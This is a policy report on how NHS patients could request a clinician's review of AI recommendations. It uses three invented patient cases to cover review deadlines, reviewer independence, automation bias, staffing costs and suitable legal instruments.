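In a white paper, Lawton and colleagues recommend letting clinicians decide whether to tell patients about AI, except for critical uses that each hospital should specify. They also want hospitals to have a central contact point for questions about AI. They base these recommendations on Shared CAIRE, a project involving the University of York that tested AI advice in mock consultations. Many of the clinicians did not mention the software, because doing so might interrupt the conversation or make the patient doubt them. The Professional Standards Authority, by contrast, wants patients to be told consistently when AI is involved in their care.

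The case for discretion depends on there being a clinician who talks to the patient and takes responsibility for the advice. Dennis has no such clinician, and Ruth never meets her radiologist, so a line about the software in a letter would not interrupt a conversation with a clinician. A doctor discussing insulin with a patient could still choose when to mention the software.

The next risk is that patients know about the right but can't use it. NHS England's *Martha's Rule*, which includes the core standards for the existing scheme, says hospitals should make sure that language, disability, confidence or lack of a digital device doesn't put anyone at a disadvantage. For AI reviews, this means taking requests by phone, post and in person as well as through an app, and accepting them from relatives and carers, with the patient's agreement where possible. Dennis's wife, for example, is more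 likely than he is to see a change in the mole on his back.

Whoever takes the request should ask what has changed since the software assessed the case, and pass the answer to the reviewer. But patients should not have to give a reason for the request, because someone who can't explain a worry well may still be right.

### A deadline and a suitable reviewer

The deadline for a review should depend on how quickly a wrong recommendation could cause harm. Data protection law allows a month, which may be tolerable for some results but not for Hanif's. The arrangements for the three invented cases might be as follows.

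| | Deadline | Reviewer | What the reviewer examines first | What the reviewer can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | One week, or the next working day if she reports a new symptom such as coughing up blood | A consultant radiologist who did not report the first X-ray | The X-ray and any earlier ones, without the label or the first report | Order a CT scan |
| Dennis | Three working days | An NHS dermatologist | The photographs and his account of any changes | Return him to the urgent pathway for an appointment or biopsy |
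| Hanif | One hour | A GP or urgent care clinician | Hanif himself, by phone, before reading the app's advice | Send him to A&E or book an appointment |

These deadlines are illustrations, but a normal deadline and a shorter one for warning signs would suit most services. Trained staff should use a short written list of these signs to sort the requests. If the software that gave the first answer also decided how urgent the request was, the same mistake could make the answer wrong and delay the review that would correct it. Hanif should also be told immediately to go to A&E if the pain gets worse, without waiting for the call.

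A deadline needs a consequence if the hospital misses it. If nobody has looked at Dennis's photographs within three days, the hospital could automatically give him a clinic appointment. The hospital would then have a good reason to do the remote review on time, since an appointment takes longer than a review.

A reviewer without the right skills may replace a correct answer with a wrong one, and the junior trainees' results in the ear study suggest that being a registered doctor is not enough. The reviewer should be someone who regularly makes the same kind of judgement, preferably sometimes without AI. Dermatologists who do second reads for patients with black or brown skin could keep in practice that way if they look at the photographs before the AI's label.

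The reviewer needs to be independent as well as skilled. Under Martha's Rule, the reviewer must not be directly responsible for the patient's ongoing care. For AI, hospitals should also bar reviewers who work for the company that made the software. The dermatologists who do second reads for DERM's maker may be excellent, but patients who doubt the company's product will want someone outside the company to check it.

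### What the reviewer sees first

A reviewer who has only a summary will miss whatever it leaves out. Ruth's reviewer needs the full-size X-ray and any earlier ones, because a shadow that has grown since last year is far more worrying than one that has not. For Hanif, a transcript of the app's questions may not help much, and it would be quicker for the reviewer to ask him where it hurts. In one version of the York experiment, clinicians could read the AI's conversation with the patient, and some complained that they had to search it for useful facts.

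The reviewer should then record an opinion before seeing the AI's answer or any earlier report, so that the review does not merely confirm an existing conclusion.

Reviewers who read independently, without the software's label to reassure them, may overturn more right answers. In the earlier example, 200 of 1,000 requests concern wrong results, and review adds 56 correct results. Suppose those reviewers have seen the label. The NHS mammogram readers found 71% of missed cancers without the software. If independent reviewers correct the same share of the wrong results but overturn 6% of the right ones, they add 94 correct results. They do better than the other reviewers unless they overturn more than about 11% of the right results.

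Independent review does worse in routine checks. If only 20 of 1,000 results are wrong, the independent reviewers in this example reduce the number of correct results by about 45, while the other reviewers reduce it by about 21. Independent reading also takes longer, which is another reason to keep it for doubtful cases.

After recording an opinion, the reviewer should see the AI's answer, since the software may have detected something she missed. She can change her mind but should note why. If her opinion of Ruth's X-ray still differs from the AI's answer, a CT scan could settle it. If no further test can settle a case, the hospital could ask a third clinician.

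### Other ways to resist automation bias

Hospitals could also change what the software shows. Shared CAIRE tested this with doctors who treat diabetes or work in obstetrics. In consultations with actors playing patients, the diabetes doctors decided whether to start insulin, and the obstetric doctors decided whether to advise a caesarean section. Each doctor did three consultations, with versions chosen at random from six. One version had no AI, and in the others a simulated AI system gave information, a recommendation or both. In two versions, the AI had already talked to the patient. For each specialty, the researchers wrote one case in which the AI followed clinical guidance, one in which it went against the guidance, and one in which it oversimplified an uncertain decision.

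The clinicians generally preferred the version that displayed relevant facts, such as the risk of the womb tearing, without recommending anything. When the AI made a recommendation they disagreed with, several felt confused or doubted themselves. One felt some pressure to start insulin, but would otherwise have been more comfortable continuing with lifestyle changes. Lawton and colleagues contrast this with an Alan Turing Institute survey in which 54% of 929 doctors said they would be confident ignoring an AI recommendation they disagreed with. Doctors may find this harder than they expect when a patient is waiting for an answer.

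These interviews are good evidence of what disagreeing with software feels like, but they do not establish that doctors make fewer mistakes when software gives only information. A number can also mislead doctors, as one misled Rosbach's pathologists. Lawton and colleagues recognise that a hospital can turn information into a recommendation by linking it to a fixed protocol. If every risk score above 10% leads to a scan, a score of 11% is in effect an instruction to scan. Some services can't work without a recommendation. For example, DERM has to label Dennis's mole before the hospital can discharge him.

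Showing the software's uncertainty may help if the figures are *calibrated*, meaning that about 98 of every 100 moles given a 98% chance of being benign are benign. But among 1,000 such moles, about 20 would not be benign, and the figure doesn't show which ones. It could even reassure a dermatologist who had noticed something odd, as low scores seem to have done with the mammogram readers. Hospitals could make better use of these figures by automatically sending every doubtful case to a clinician, which would also protect patients who never ask for a review.

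Another method is to plant test cases. Airport X-ray machines do this by inserting pictures of weapons into images of real bags, to keep staff alert and measure how much they miss. Ruth's hospital could give each radiologist one old X-ray a day that has a confirmed tumour and a false "normal" label. A radiologist who sees 50 "normal" labels a day, as in the earlier example, would then see a wrong one daily instead of about once a fortnight. If the radiologists found 40 tumours in 100 such tests, their true detection rate would probably be between 30% and 50%.

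The tests would take up about 2% of reading time, and the hospital would have to keep them out of patients' records. It is less certain that they would make radiologists more careful with real patients, whose tumours may be subtler than those in the tests. Even so, the hospital could measure how many errors its reviewers miss, which is much better than assuming they catch them.

Training alone does not seem to be enough, since the trained doctors in Pakistan still did much worse with flawed advice. Lawton and colleagues want companies to teach clinicians what a tool is for, what data it learned from and what thresholds it uses, and want hospitals to give staff protected time to learn. This would help a radiologist know which tumours the software tends to miss. But companies benefit from making their products look reliable, so hospitals should add examples of mistakes the tool has made with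 their own patients.

Clinicians also need to know that their employer does not expect them to defer to the software, and Lawton and colleagues want this stated in written guidance. The hospital should then make sure that rejecting a label in its computer system is not much more work than accepting one, since that would undermine the guidance.

### Acting on the review and learning from it

A reviewer who finds an error should be able to change the plan and book the next step directly. Dennis may lose weeks if his dermatologist has to write to his GP, who then has to refer him again. Under the standards for Martha's Rule, a reviewer who lacks the right expertise can instead arrange prompt access to a clinician who has it.

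The patient also needs reasons. If a letter only confirms the result, Ruth can't tell whether anyone opened the image, and she may be more reassured than she should be. A better letter would name the reviewer and explain what they looked at, whether they formed a view before seeing the software's answer, and which symptoms she should come back with. The evaluation of Martha's Rule found that hospitals need to explain more clearly what they have done after a call. If Ruth hears nothing, she won't know whether someone reviewed her result carefully or her request was lost.

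Finally, the hospital should log every request for review. Without a log, it could correct the same fault for one patient after another without noticing the pattern. The log should contain the reviewer's first opinion, the AI's answer, the final decision and what later turned out to be true. The NHS could then calculate how often reviewers correct wrong answers and how often they overturn right ones.

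A single hospital would be slow to learn how often reviews correct wrong results. If it received 100 requests a year, 20 of them about wrong results, and reviewers corrected 8 of those 20, the true correction rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 60%. Hospitals should therefore pool their logs nationally, as they already do with data on Martha's Rule, and include a random sample of results that nobody questioned.

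The Professional Standards Authority suggests that the MHRA's Yellow Card reports should separate faults in a product from problems in how people use it, such as poor training or a misunderstood output. This would help identify who has to act, which would be DERM's maker if the tool mislabels sharp photographs, but the clinic if the photographs are blurred. The Authority also wants professionals to be able to report AI errors without blame if they have used the tool properly. Otherwise, a reviewer who fears an investigation of a colleague might leave the error out of the log. HSSIB wants patients to have easy ways to raise concerns and share their experiences, so that they can influence how the NHS governs AI.

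### How much clinicians' time it would take

Suppose that AI systems make a million important recommendations a year, 3% of patients ask for a review, and each review takes 10 minutes. Clinicians would spend 5,000 hours a year on 30,000 reviews. Reviewing every case would take about 167,000 hours. The table shows how the total changes with the share of patients who ask, assuming a full-time clinician works about 2,000 hours a year.

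| Patients who ask | Reviews | Clinician hours | Full-time clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 167 | Less than 0.1 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 1,667 | 0.8 |
| 3% | 30,000 | 5,000 | 2.5 |
| 10% | 100,000 | 16,667 | 8.3 |
| 100% (every case reviewed) | 1,000,000 | 166,667 | 83 |

Use of Martha's Rule suggests that 3% may be too high. Hospitals received 1,180 calls in March 2026, equivalent to less than 0.1% of the about 1.5 million admissions in a typical month. However, many patients have no cause to call, and the scheme did not yet cover every ward. A letter telling Dennis that no doctor has looked at his mole, with a number to ring, would probably prompt more requests than a poster. Demand may also grow with publicity, as it has under Martha's Rule, where calls reached a record 1,678 in July 2026.

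The sum leaves out the work that follows a review. If reviewers changed about 10% of the results, 30,000 requests would lead to roughly 3,000 further appointments or tests. At 20 minutes each, these would take another 1,000 hours of clinicians' time, and the hospital would also have to pay for any scans and biopsies. Some of this work would prevent more expensive treatment later, but the hospital would have to provide the appointments now.

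To offer Hanif a call within an hour at any time of day, the NHS needs to keep one clinician available day and night. That takes 8,760 hours a year, which is more than all 30,000 reviews would take, and most of those hours would pass without a request.

It would therefore be sensible to send urgent requests to a service that already works around the clock. Staff used NHS Pathways, the software behind 111 and 999 calls, to triage about 27.0 million calls in the year to July 2026 (*NHS Pathways monthly triage data July 2026*, 2026). Another 30,000 requests would add about 0.1%. But Hanif should go straight to a clinician, because a call handler would ask him a second set of scripted questions before he reached anyone who could judge whether the script suited him.

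The extra hours amount to only two or three radiologists across the whole NHS, but a small hospital with one vacancy may have nobody free on the day Ruth calls. Trusts could share reviewers, since a radiologist in Leeds can read an image from Kent. This would also make it easier to find a reviewer who does not know the first radiologist.

### Which rules could contain each part

No single existing instrument can do all of this. An Act of Parliament can give patients an enforceable right, but it is a poor place to specify when a label should appear on a radiologist's screen. Medical device rules can cover that, but they don't provide anyone for Ruth to call.

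A clause in the NHS Standard Contract, which sets terms for hospitals and other providers, could require a clinician to review AI recommendations when patients ask, without a new Act. It could follow the approach taken with Martha's Rule. The 2026/27 contract requires all NHS trusts to implement the three components of Martha's Rule by 31 March 2027. NHS England's accompanying core standards set out what a hospital must achieve but let it decide how, and inspectors can use them to check its progress. But the bodies that pay for care enforce the contract, so a patient whose request for a review went unanswered could only complain.

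| Part of the right | Most suitable instrument | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Telling the patient | Statute, with wording set by the standard contract | The duty already exists for solely automated decisions but not for cases like Ruth's |
| A way to ask without an app | Standard contract | Hospitals can copy the phone lines and access standards of Martha's Rule |
| A deadline | Regulations under data protection law, and the standard contract for other cases | Ministers can already set deadlines for solely automated decisions |
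| A competent, independent reviewer | Standard contract | The required skills differ between services, and commissioners can check them |
| The original data | Clinical safety standards and device approval | The product has to keep the data, and the hospital has to make it available |
| An opinion recorded before the AI's answer appears | Device approval and clinical safety standards | A hospital can't hide the label if the product always displays it |
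| Authority to change the plan | Statute and the standard contract | Patients need a firm guarantee, and hospitals need to rearrange their booking systems |
| Reasons for the patient | Statute, with detail in guidance | A patient who wants to challenge the review needs to know its basis |
| A log for safety monitoring | Clinical safety standards, standard contract and device approval | Hospitals, the NHS nationally and manufacturers each hold part of the information |

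The NHS Constitution is missing from the table because its rights come from other laws. It would be useful as a single, plain statement of what patients can ask for. Ministers could begin by adding a pledge that patients may ask a clinician to review an important AI recommendation. Ruth could quote the pledge to her hospital, which would have to take it into account, but she could not enforce it directly. If Parliament later created a legal right to review, the Constitution could list it as a right.

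Dennis's case would need the least new law. Ministers could use their existing powers over solely automated decisions to shorten the one-month deadline, and the regulator could state in its final guidance that only a clinician is qualified to review a diagnosis. For Ruth, ministers would have to narrow the definition of meaningful human involvement, or Parliament would have to create a right that applies even after a clinician has signed off the result. Until then, a contract clause could give her a second reading in practice.

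None of the instruments covers Hanif's case, because the standard contract does not cover GP practices' core services. But the NHS owns the NHS App, so NHS England could build a button and a phone number for reaching a clinician into the triage tool before every App user has it in April 2028.
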